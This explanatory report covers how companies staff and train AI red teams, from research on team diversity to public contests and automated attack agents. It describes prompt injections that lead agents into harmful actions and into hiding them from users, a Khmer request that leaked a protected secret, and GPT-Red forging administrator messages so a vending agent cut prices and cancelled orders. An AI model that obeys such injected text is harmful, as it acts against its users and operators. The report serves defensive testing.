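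OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* advertises a senior job testing products such as Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI asks for at least seven years of penetration testing or equivalent offensive experience. It also asks for mastery of containers, Kubernetes (a system for managing them) and the automated pipelines that release software, which many reliability engineers use every day. But it lists site reliability engineering only among the "bonus points". An earlier advertisement, OpenAI's *Security Engineer*, also listed reliability engineering as a bonus, but would accept exceptional accomplishments in place of the seven years. Both jobs were for experienced specialists, so the advertisements are weak evidence of who could succeed in a junior post.

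OpenAI's advertisement for a *Staff Security Reliability Engineer* also looked specifically for an experienced reliability engineer, but that job is to build and run secure infrastructure. O'Reilly's *To All the SREs I’ve Loved* describes its writer's move from reliability work to security, but calls it a return to a "first passion", which suggests an earlier interest in security that most entrants would lack.

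Reliability engineers might also enter by building the systems that other red teamers use. The duties of OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist Cyber* include building automated testing infrastructure. FAR.AI, a research group that does red teaming for AI developers, has advertised for an *Infrastructure Engineer* to run the computing cluster its researchers use. Someone in that job would keep thousands of tests running but might never read the models' answers. To become a red teamer, she would also need time to practise attacks and learn to recognise harmful answers, which a model can give even when the server is working perfectly.

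## Kinds of diversity and what mixed teams find

In a mixed team, a reliability engineer who can't yet recognise a harmful answer can work beside a colleague who can. That is a sound reason to mix teams, but recruiters often make the broader claim that diverse teams find more flaws. Whether they do depends partly on what "diverse" means. People use the word for differences in profession, ways of reasoning, language and culture, and demographic group, such as age, sex or ethnicity. A team can be diverse in one of these ways but not the others. For example, five security engineers from five countries may all start by looking for SQL injection.

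### Four meanings of a diverse team

Professions teach people to notice different things. At the retailer, a penetration tester will try changing the customer number in a request, and a data engineer will ask which nightly job feeds the retrieval store. A returns clerk might know that the warehouse sometimes posts a replacement before anyone has closed the claim, so she would check whether the assistant also refunds a customer who already has a new kettle. The penetration tester could see the same refund in a chat and not realise it was a mistake.

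People in the same profession can reason differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners who all came from computer science but disagreed about whether red teaming was a search or a classification task. One of the retailer's testers might spend an hour following up a single odd reply and discover that the assistant gives store credit to anyone who sounds upset enough. Another might test every product type against every returns rule and find that the assistant applies the mattress rule to cots. Each would probably miss the flaw the other found. A CV seldom shows how someone reasons, so an employer would have to watch candidates work.

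A tester's language skills matter most obviously when the assistant gives false advice in Somali and only one tester can read it. Cultural knowledge can matter even when everyone writes in English. Suppose a customer asks for a retirement present for a Chinese colleague and the assistant recommends a clock. In Mandarin, "giving a clock" sounds like attending someone's deathbed, but translation software wouldn't reveal this because the conversation is already in English.

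Members of a demographic group may notice treatment that others miss. A tester in her seventies might see that the assistant becomes patronising once a customer mentions her age. Once someone suspects this, anyone can test it by sending the same claim with an age of 75 and an age of 35, a hundred times each. Demographic variety therefore seems more useful for deciding what to test than for running the test. The retailer also shouldn't treat one tester's reaction as the view of everyone her age.

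### Research on team performance

Researchers have two main theories about diverse teams, with opposite implications. The first is that members who know different things give the team more knowledge to draw on. The second is that people favour those who resemble them, so a diverse team has more conflict and communicates less well.

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 615 reports containing 2,638 measurements of how diversity relates to performance. They treated three kinds of diversity separately:

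| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related | Length of service; job function | 0.042 |
| Cognitive | Level of education; subject of degree | 0.020 |
| Demographic | Gender; age | 0.014 |

All three correlations are tiny, on a scale where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.042 means that the team with more job-related diversity would perform better in about 51 per cent of randomly picked pairs. Wallrich and colleagues had decided before starting to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter.

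The figure for demographic diversity may be slightly too high, because studies that found a clearly negative relationship seem to have been less likely to be published. As Wallrich and colleagues point out, the case for equal opportunities doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

Earlier meta-analyses found somewhat more favourable results for job-related diversity. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* lists five that found correlations between 0.06 and 0.13 for differences in functional background (the kinds of work people have done). One of the five found the largest benefit in design and cross-functional teams. *Fostering Creativity in Intercultural and Interdisciplinary Teams* cites an average correlation of 0.16 between job-relevant diversity and innovation, and no significant relationship between differences in background and innovation. A 2010 meta-analysis that Wallrich and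 colleagues summarise found that cultural diversity had no significant link with performance but a correlation of 0.16 with creativity.

Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the correlation for job-related diversity falls between −0.15 and 0.23 in 80 per cent of cases, so in some settings it does harm. Across all kinds of diversity, the average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. Top management teams supplied 43 per cent of the data, but red teaming is probably more like research than like running a company.

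The retailer may be able to influence whether its mixed team does better or worse than average. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes computer models in which varied reasoning helps when the problem is complex and the members are competent at it. It also discusses fault lines, where several differences coincide. If all the retailer's engineers are young men in London and all its linguists are older women in Manila, any disagreement about method may divide the team into those two groups. Moving one of the engineers to Manila might help more than recruiting another person.

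The retailer can learn little from this research about ways of reasoning, because a degree subject is a poor measure of how somebody thinks. A more basic problem is that most of these studies gave each team a score, such as its company's profits or a manager's rating, while a red team produces a list of flaws. Two testers who barely speak to each other can still produce a longer list than either would alone. How much longer depends on how much their findings overlap.

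### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Suppose two testers examine the retailer's assistant separately for a week. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. Together they found 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5). The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many they both missed.

The second tester found 5 of the first tester's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If she was no more likely to find those flaws than any others, she probably found about a quarter of all the flaws in the system. Her 15 flaws are a quarter of 60, so the estimate is

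total flaws = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Thirty flaws would then remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With three shared flaws instead of five, it would be 100, and with seven it would be about 43. The testers also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. If one hid instructions in white text and the other hid them in the file's title, a developer might count that as one flaw or two.

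A less obvious problem is that the formula underestimates the total when the testers resemble each other. Suppose the assistant has 80 flaws, 40 in its web code and 40 in its answers in languages other than English. The retailer hires two penetration testers who speak only English. Each independently finds half of the web flaws, so they find 20 each and share about 10. The formula gives (20 × 20) / 10 = 40, which is the right number of web flaws but only half of the total. Together the testers have found about 30 flaws, so they would report that about 10 remain, when the true number is about 50.

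The same thing happens on a smaller scale within one subject. Two people who took the same course will both try the attacks it taught, so their findings will overlap more than they would by chance. The formula then gives a low estimate of the flaws left, although the overlap shows only that the testers think alike.

Suppose the retailer replaces one of the penetration testers with a linguist who finds half of the language flaws. The pair would find 40 flaws instead of 30, but no flaw would be found by both, so the formula would require dividing by zero. If they shared one flaw, the estimate would be 400. The estimate is therefore too low when the testers are similar and can be far too high when they are very different. The retailer would do better to have two people test the web code and another two test the languages, then add the two estimates.

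The linguist adds ten flaws because the example assumes she is as good at her work as the penetration tester is at his. If she found only 5 of the language flaws, the pair would find 25, and the second penetration tester would have been the better choice. Variety helps when a new member can find things the others can't, and not everyone who is different from them can do that.

### How Microsoft's team changed

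Microsoft's AI red team is the best-documented example of a team that became more varied. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar started it in 2018, according to the founder's column in SC Media, although CSO Online gives the year as 2019. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the field was so small that people joked about fitting everyone in it on a 14-foot catamaran.

In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 Microsoft article, Ray recounts that the team at first followed the company's usual model and brought together cybersecurity experts. They attacked machine learning systems that sort and score things, and published their tools, their process and a list of the ways such systems fail.

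When the team had to rebuild its methods for GPT-4 in 2022, the testers also had to reconsider who an attacker might be. They had been imitating hostile governments and organised criminals, but Siva Kumar explains in the column that foul-mouthed children and adults with little technical ability could now do damage too. Harm might also occur without an attacker, as when a user whose pet has just died turns to an assistant for comfort and gets bad medical advice. Siva Kumar argues that people experienced in simulating distressed users need to test for this, and that the technology industry understands security failures better than psychological ones.

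Forough Poursabzi led another group, drawn from across Microsoft, that was already studying whether generative AI could hurt people, deliberately or otherwise. The two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others. By 2026 the members included a psychologist and a specialist in bioweapons. The team spoke 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and Siva Kumar says 95 per cent of its members spoke more than one. Some had no college degree, and some had been in prison.

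Ray says the red team passes the problems it finds to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious each threat is. Microsoft's conventional red team also remains separate, but Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two red teams increasingly work together because agents combine ordinary software risks with new ones. A retailer with four testers could copy this division of labour by borrowing a statistician when it needs one.

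Microsoft now considers even this team too narrow. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an alliance with outside experts, saying that no single internal team could supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing requires. The company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join particular tests.

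Microsoft's history is good evidence for hiring people who know about a harm before testing for it, but weaker evidence that variety itself improves a team. The company's targets, tools and staff all changed within a few years, so nobody can say how much the new members contributed. Microsoft hasn't published a count of the flaws that the linguist or the neuroscientist found, or compared the mixed team with a team of security engineers on the same product. The accounts come from the team and from Microsoft, which sells AI products and has an interest in describing the testing as thorough.

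### NVIDIA's exchange of skills

NVIDIA built a narrower mix, with offensive security professionals and data scientists on one team. In its introduction to the team, NVIDIA describes who could do each part of an assessment. Security people can map the system and look for ordinary vulnerabilities. Machine learning researchers can handle attacks on the model, such as evasion and poisoning, and people who work on responsible AI can handle harm and abuse.

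NVIDIA prefers to put data science and security skills on the same team or on neighbouring ones, rather than in separate departments. It gives the example of programmers who pass a language model's output straight to a Python command that runs it as code. An attacker can then use prompt injection to make the model write harmful code, which the server will run. A data scientist who tests only the model might report just that it sometimes writes strange code. A security tester might notice the dangerous command but assume that outsiders can't control what reaches it. They need to combine their findings to see that an attacker can take over the server.

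NVIDIA calls the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". Its evidence is that security people on the team have contributed to academic papers and data scientists have received credit for CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). That is encouraging for entrants, because finding a catalogued vulnerability is real security work. But NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the data scientists received credit, how long they took or how much help they had. People who volunteer for such a team may also have been unusually interested in security from the start.

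### Exercises open to the public

Public exercises let outsiders see more of what varied testers find. The earliest evidence of this kind comes from people who had started attacking chatbots on their own. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees' jobs included penetration tester, machine learning engineer, game designer, artist and stock-keeper at a cannabis farm.

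Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from these interviews. They describe the activity as a team effort because people borrowed and adapted one another's prompts, even though few interviewees belonged to a formal team. Some ideas came from far outside computing. One interviewee described people who took inspiration from the wording of religious services.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models and the job have both changed. It shows that people without security training were finding ways to manipulate language models from the beginning. It can't show which professions were best at it, because the researchers deliberately avoided counting and recruited only people who were already known for it. The group was also less varied by gender. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

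Inie and colleagues also mention an experiment with 92 people from different backgrounds. Participants with no computing training could jailbreak models, but those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often. This suggests that outsiders can start red teaming without training but would still benefit from it.

#### The American exercises of 2024

In September and October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise as part of a NIST pilot programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers specifically invited data scientists, security professionals, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, among others. Participants attacked three language models in a capture-the-flag contest, scoring points for each target they broke. They tried to get harmful food advice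 from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television.

A second exercise took place that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The red teamers came from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest. They formed two teams and tested office software from four developers, including a tool that made videos from text and one that answered questions about documents. They looked for six categories of risk from a NIST framework and judged how useful the framework was for this testing.

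*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing people by score still produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. This is useful to employers who worry that varied recruitment means lower standards. But the paper doesn't give scores by profession or compare the backgrounds of the top 30 with those of all 457 entrants. If lawyers, for example, made up a tenth of the entrants and a third of the top 30, the retailer would have a reason to recruit from its legal department, but if they made up a tenth of both groups, being a lawyer made no difference.

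#### Singapore's tests in many languages

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise designed around language and culture. The participants were 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and more than 300 other people who took part online. They tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and in a regional language, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users, not attackers.

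Before the exercise, experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. Local knowledge affected what people tested, and a team in California might have left out both.

In the half-day session, the experts collected 1,335 successful examples, 86 per cent of which needed only one message. Questions that sounded complimentary worked particularly well. Models asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people gave biased answers, though the question contains no insult for a filter to catch.

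Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes and English for 30.6 per cent. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language affected the result. The figures are shares of the successes, not success rates, so they would be the same if the models were equally biased in English and regional languages and the testers had written 69.4 per cent of their prompts in regional languages. IMDA's summary separates the results by language and type of bias but doesn't compare linguists with sociologists, and no group of security engineers did the same task.

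In a second challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether applications leaked confidential data. One application revealed its secret in English only after 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, but in Khmer it did so immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the model may not have connected "special words" in Khmer with the information it was supposed to protect.

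This single case doesn't show how often safeguards are weaker in Khmer, but it suggests that someone who reads Khmer can do more than catch insulting or false answers. She may also find the quickest way to steal data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, Ramiah of IMDA warns that safeguards can also fail when users switch to another script or to regional slang.

#### Gray Swan's contests

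Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs much larger contests with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

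*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants and a harder task. Participants had to use indirect prompt injection to make an agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of what had happened. About 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes, and the success rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve on a single attempt, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

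A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes to the wording, and found five groups of them. The largest group persuaded models that they were inside a simulation with its own control panel, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote every attack in that group, three others each wrote one of the next three groups, and several people wrote the fifth.

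The four most widely applicable ideas came from four different people, so a team with only the best of them would have missed the other three ideas. The results support having several strong testers who think differently, rather than relying on one excellent tester. They don't show whether those testers should come from different professions, because the main results compare models, settings and strategies, not the participants' backgrounds.

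### People who choose to take part

All these exercises relied on volunteers. People who spend a month of evenings attacking AI agents probably enjoy it and expect to be good at it, so one linguist's success may be weak evidence of how well linguists who have never wanted to try would do. Participants who do badly may also stop early, so those who contribute the most data are likely to be the ones with talent or time. The prizes may also skew the results. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid for the number and speed of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse an attack that worked instead of looking for a new kind of flaw.

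This objection rules out any claim that a typical linguist or data scientist would make a good red teamer. It matters less for a company that also plans to ask for volunteers. If the retailer invites its 600 office staff to try attacking a copy of the assistant and 30 turn up, those 30 will also be self-selected, and they will resemble contest entrants more than they resemble the other 570. It would therefore be useful for the retailer to know that people from outside security often did well in contests.

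No one can yet tell how entrants' professions affect their scores, because an organiser would need to record the profession and experience of every entrant, including those who scored nothing, and publish them with the scores. Even then, a difference between professions might reflect the task. For example, sociologists should do well at finding stereotypes. The wording of the organisers' instructions can also affect the results.

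The best comparison would assign people at random. The retailer could form several pairs of security testers and several that each combine a security tester with a returns clerk, then give each pair the same two days with the same version of the assistant. It should count the distinct serious flaws each pair found, treating forty versions of one trick as one flaw. With only a few pairs of each kind, the result could easily be due to chance, but it would address the question more directly than any of the exercises above.

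### Invented colleagues

Varied testers are expensive, so some companies may prefer to simulate them. Microsoft's testers already play characters, such as a teenager pulling a prank or a known adversary trying to steal data. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model play such characters.

Their tool starts with a harmful request that the target model is likely to refuse. A second model then rewrites the request as a particular person might put it. The researchers wrote four of these personas, two of them experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). The tool can also generate personas. It proposes a new one, scores how well it suits the request on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps it if it scores at least as high as the current one.

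Deng and colleagues compared this with an existing tool that rewrites requests by type of risk and style of attack. Averaged over six target models, the existing tool succeeded 15.3 per cent of the time. Adding the historical revisionist raised the success rate to 25.7 per cent, and adding invented experts raised it to 22.3 per cent. The mother and the yoga instructor lowered it slightly, to 14.3 and 13.3 per cent. Personas seem to have helped when they had a motive and relevant skills, whereas details such as age and occupation mostly changed the wording.

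The researchers also found that invented personas produced more diverse prompts, but they measured diversity by how few words the prompts shared. Two prompts can share few words and still exploit the same weakness, as when a yoga instructor and a political strategist both ask for dangerous information "for a story". The experiment therefore shows that some personas make attacks more successful, but not whether a set of personas finds more kinds of flaw.

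Eleven practitioners then tried a version that let them write personas and edit the resulting prompts. All were surprised by some of the prompts their own personas produced, and several used the suggestions when they were stuck. Those who edited the prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). These figures are only suggestive, because there were just eleven people and they all used the tools in the same order. But they are consistent with the tool working best as a source of ideas for a person who then does the testing.

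Some participants also found it easier to write harmful material in a fictional character's voice than in their own. One who had tried both said writing "I" felt too close. Writing as a character could make the work less distressing, but it may also make the tests less like what real customers would say.

The participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human testers. One said most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not a member of it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotyped. They recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of what a group is supposedly like. For high-stakes subjects, they want someone from the community to review the persona or help write it.

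Invented testers can also share blind spots, much as three copies of one model share a weakness. In the experiment, GPT-4o both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. The retailer could use such a tool to simulate forty Somali-speaking customers with different ages, jobs and tempers who all ask about the recalled heater. If the model's Somali is poor, it may accept the false advice in all forty conversations.

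## Whether to retrain staff or hire security specialists

The retailer's red team needs knowledge of both models and security. The company could retrain some of its engineers, hire penetration testers, or teach its existing security staff about AI. The argument for retraining engineers has four premises:

1. Specialists are too scarce to hire.
2. Technical staff can learn the security skills at an acceptable cost.
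3. Once trained, they find flaws that specialists miss.
4. The work will still need people after they finish training.

The retailer doesn't need all four premises to be true, since retraining might be cheaper even if specialists were easy to find. But if engineers can't learn the skills, or software soon takes over the work, the retailer will have wasted its money on retraining even if specialists are scarce. The third premise matters most to an employer that already has one specialist and is choosing a second tester.

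### How scarce specialists are

Experienced security people seem hard to hire. SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026) draws on 947 respondents, most of them security leaders, and reports that 55 per cent of senior hires take six months or longer. Expert, senior and mid-level posts account for 72 per cent of recruitment difficulty, while only 4 per cent of organisations struggle to fill entry-level posts. A retailer that can teach could therefore probably hire a junior security person fairly quickly, an option the four premises omit.

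SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of respondents chose lacking the right staff over lacking enough staff as their bigger problem. SANS concludes that employers should invest in their existing staff's skills, but it benefits from that conclusion because it sells training. The finding also concerns gaps within existing security teams, so it supports teaching those teams about AI at least as much as moving engineers into security.

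SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports an AI Workforce Consortium finding that 28.5 per cent of security job advertisements in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 per cent a year earlier. Advertisements with senior titles grew by 65 per cent and those with junior titles by 5.9 per cent. This is weak evidence of a general rush for experienced people, because more than nine in ten advertisements have neither kind of title. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* puts senior titles at about 6.7 per cent of the advertisements and junior titles at 0.7 per cent. "AI skills" could also mean anything from attacking models to using a chatbot to write reports.

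The consortium has commercial interests. Cisco founded it with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the job site Indeed and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*. Several of these companies sell AI products or training, and Indeed sells job advertising.

Other evidence suggests that security people are becoming easier to find. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) cites data from the recruitment company CyberSN showing that security job postings fell to a four-year low in 2026. The consortium found 9.5 per cent growth in the six months to March, so the two counts probably cover different places or periods. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) quotes Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant who has seen a "staggering" number of security professionals laid off over three years because of AI. Many told him their employers were cutting payroll to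 pay for AI investments. Some of those laid off might be glad to learn AI red teaming.

For its careers guide, SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 job postings in September 2026 and described ten AI security roles. Employers were hiring for four of these by name, including AI Red Team Engineer. Five were existing security jobs with AI duties added, and the tenth was real work that no employer had yet given a title. In *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, Geller (2026) puts the number of AI security specialists that businesses are seeking in the hundreds, across all the roles SANS tracks. None of these figures counts AI red teamers separately.

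The number of job advertisements doesn't show how hard the jobs are to fill. A few hundred vacancies could attract thousands of penetration testers or very few suitable applicants. The retailer could find out by advertising the job for a month. If nobody suitable applies, its requirements may be too strict, since someone with two years of web testing might be able to do the job after some training.

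### The case for training security staff instead

Givre argues in *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming* that the hardest thing to teach is the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail, and that security people already have it. AI engineers measure success by how well a system works. When they test their own models, they tend to check for harmful content, while a security tester is more likely to check whether text hidden in a document can make an agent take an unauthorised action.

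Security people can also reuse much of what they know. A tester who has studied SQL injection will recognise a hidden instruction in an invoice as untrusted data that has entered a trusted part of the system. If the retailer's assistant can issue refunds that the customer couldn't, she will treat that as a failure of access control. She will also ask who can write to the retrieval store, much as she would ask who can change outside software the company uses.

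Givre thinks such a tester needs to learn only four further topics:

- how an application combines instructions, messages and documents into a model's input
- how retrieval works
- what permissions an agent's tools have
- how to test a system that may answer differently each time

Givre thinks none of these requires a background in machine learning. The SANS careers guide partly supports this, since half of the ten roles it lists are existing security jobs with new duties. Both sources sell training, though. Givre's company teaches AI red teaming to security practitioners, and SANS matches each role to one of its own courses.

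The first three topics do seem manageable for an experienced web tester, as long as she doesn't expect prompt injection to have a reliable fix the way SQL injection does. The fourth is much larger than it sounds. Givre is right that an attack that works in 4 of 10 attempts is still a finding, but checking whether a fix worked takes a larger test. Learning to design such a test and check its automated judge could take a penetration tester months.

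Givre also argues that companies don't ask developers to check their own code for injection flaws. This is a good reason not to let the people who built the assistant be its only testers, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who has moved to a separate team and tests systems other people built.

An organiser of the public exercise at DEF CON 31, a 2023 hacker conference, says that a new wave of "AI red teamers" don't know the field's history, although the first documented vulnerability in a machine learning model dates from 2004 and several teams have managed such risks for over a decade. The organiser also objects to calling tests for bias or embarrassing answers "red teaming", because they involve no adversary, and admits misusing the term for the DEF CON exercise.

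The dispute over the name matters little to the retailer, which has to test for false advice whatever it calls the work. The missing history matters more, because an entrant who knows how spammers misled Gmail's filter will understand sooner why someone might feed the assistant hundreds of polite, false conversations. But many web testers don't know this history either, so the complaint applies to both groups of recruits. Both could learn the main cases in a few days of reading.

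### What each kind of retraining costs

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two directions of retraining, so an employer has to make its own estimate. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, put the average pay of an American penetration tester at $125,034 a year. Suppose a machine learning engineer earns $160,000, and that each recruit needs six weeks of full-time training for work close to her old job and 20 weeks for work far from it. The cost in salary would be:

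| Recruit | To test a whole application | To measure attacks and check fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | 6 weeks, $14,400 | 20 weeks, $48,100 |
| Machine learning engineer | 20 weeks, $61,500 | 6 weeks, $18,500 |

The week counts are guesses, but the pattern would hold even if they were fairly far off. If the retailer wants someone to attack the whole application, teaching AI to a penetration tester takes less time. If it wants someone to measure attacks, teaching security to an engineer does. An employer therefore can't choose well between retraining and hiring until it has decided which work it needs done.

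The table omits several costs. When an engineer leaves her old team, somebody else has to do her work. Some people will also leave the retailer soon after training. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports SANS's figure of up to $220,000 in pay for an AI red team specialist, and another employer might offer that to an engineer the retailer has just trained. If a third of those who trained for 20 weeks left before doing useful work, the cost for each one who stayed would rise from $61,500 to about $92,000.

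An engineer learning to attack web applications also needs an experienced person to teach her and to tell her when she has missed something or is about to damage a live system. A company with no such person would have to hire one or pay an outside firm, so retraining doesn't remove the need for specialists. It makes more sense for the company to hire one specialist who can teach several engineers.

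The cheaper training route may not be available. In the SANS survey, 60 per cent of respondents named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training. A retailer whose two security engineers already work evenings can't easily spare one for a six-week course. It may have to train a data scientist instead, even if that course takes longer.

### A second specialist or someone different

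The third premise, that retrained engineers find flaws specialists miss, is plausible, but no study has isolated the effect of a tester's profession. Comparing the two groups by what specialists miss is also unfair, because specialists miss many flaws that other specialists find. Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals test the same university network. Together, the professionals found 49 different valid vulnerabilities, but none of them found more than 13. Most participants found the same two flaws, and most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people.

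A second penetration tester would therefore have added a good deal to the first one's findings. The retailer should compare adding a retrained engineer with adding another specialist, not with adding no one. The university exercise involved servers and accounts, which were familiar to all ten participants. On an assistant that is retrained weekly, a machine learning engineer has a better chance of finding something that a second penetration tester would miss. If she does, that is a reason to add her to a team that has a specialist, but it doesn't show that she could replace the specialist.

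### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because the work is changing quickly. One of the largest datasets comes from Crucible, a free practice site run by Dreadnode, a company that sells AI red-teaming tools. Users try to make protected language models reveal a secret or misuse a tool. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

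They looked at each pairing of a user with a challenge. When users automated at least some of their attempts, they eventually solved the challenge 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked entirely by hand. Only 347 pairings involved automation, about 5.2 per cent of the total. (The paper describes the 5.2 per cent in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of attacks, but the number of pairings is what fits the data.)

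Two of the successful attacks show how the approaches differed. In one challenge, a chatbot guarded a table in a database, and an automated attack succeeded on its 614th variation, which misspelt the table's name. In another, a person working by hand got the model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. Few people would have continued the first attack for so long, and a program that only varied the wording of earlier attempts might never have produced the riddle.

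Automated attacks may succeed more often partly because they make more attempts. Mulla and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, and they initially labelled every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so anyone who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts. The paper gives an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but this is too high to fit the total, and the true average was probably closer to 70. If a person and a program wrote equally good prompts, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, the person would have about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and the program about a 51 per cent chance in 70.

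The study also can't show how much of the difference was due to the users themselves. Crucible offered a chat page for manual attacks and a programming interface, with sample Python code, for automated ones. Users who automated were presumably better programmers and may have been more determined or experienced. On the other hand, Mulla and colleagues point out that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard, which would make automation look less effective than it is. They didn't report users' professions, so the results don't show that engineers did better than security specialists.

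In 2024, the results would still have been a reason to favour recruits who could program, because anyone automating an attack had to write or adapt some code, but that advantage is shrinking.

### Agents that write and run the attacks

Dreadnode described an AI agent that does the programming itself. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, tested it on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. The operator explained in ordinary English what to test and wrote no code. The agent chose the methods, ran 674 attacks, scored the results and prepared the findings in about three hours.

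The paper's main result is an attack success rate of about 85 per cent, which an entrant from data work ought to question. The paper also lists 401 full successes, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so only about 62 per cent of the attacks succeeded even partly. The higher figure seems to include 152 findings of low severity. The same model wrote and judged the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scoring can be wrong and that they didn't compare the agent's choices with an expert's. The company's experts presumably gave the instructions, so the test doesn't show that a beginner could get equally good results.

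Other agents improve the attack method as well as carrying it out. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, describes a coding agent that edits an attack program, reads the scores and edits the program again. On models held back for testing, its success rate averaged 17 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. An agent may soon write attack scripts better than a recruit who is useful mainly for that skill.

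The strongest evidence for automation comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out prompt injection. It practised against a group of models that were learning to resist. The attacker earned a reward when its attack worked within the rules, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

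Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had studied. GPT-Red found working attacks in substantially more of the scenarios than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the contestants without being able to practise on the target. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the contestants' attacks no longer worked on that model.

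GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it forged details to make its message appear to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The retailer's refund assistant could face a similar attack.

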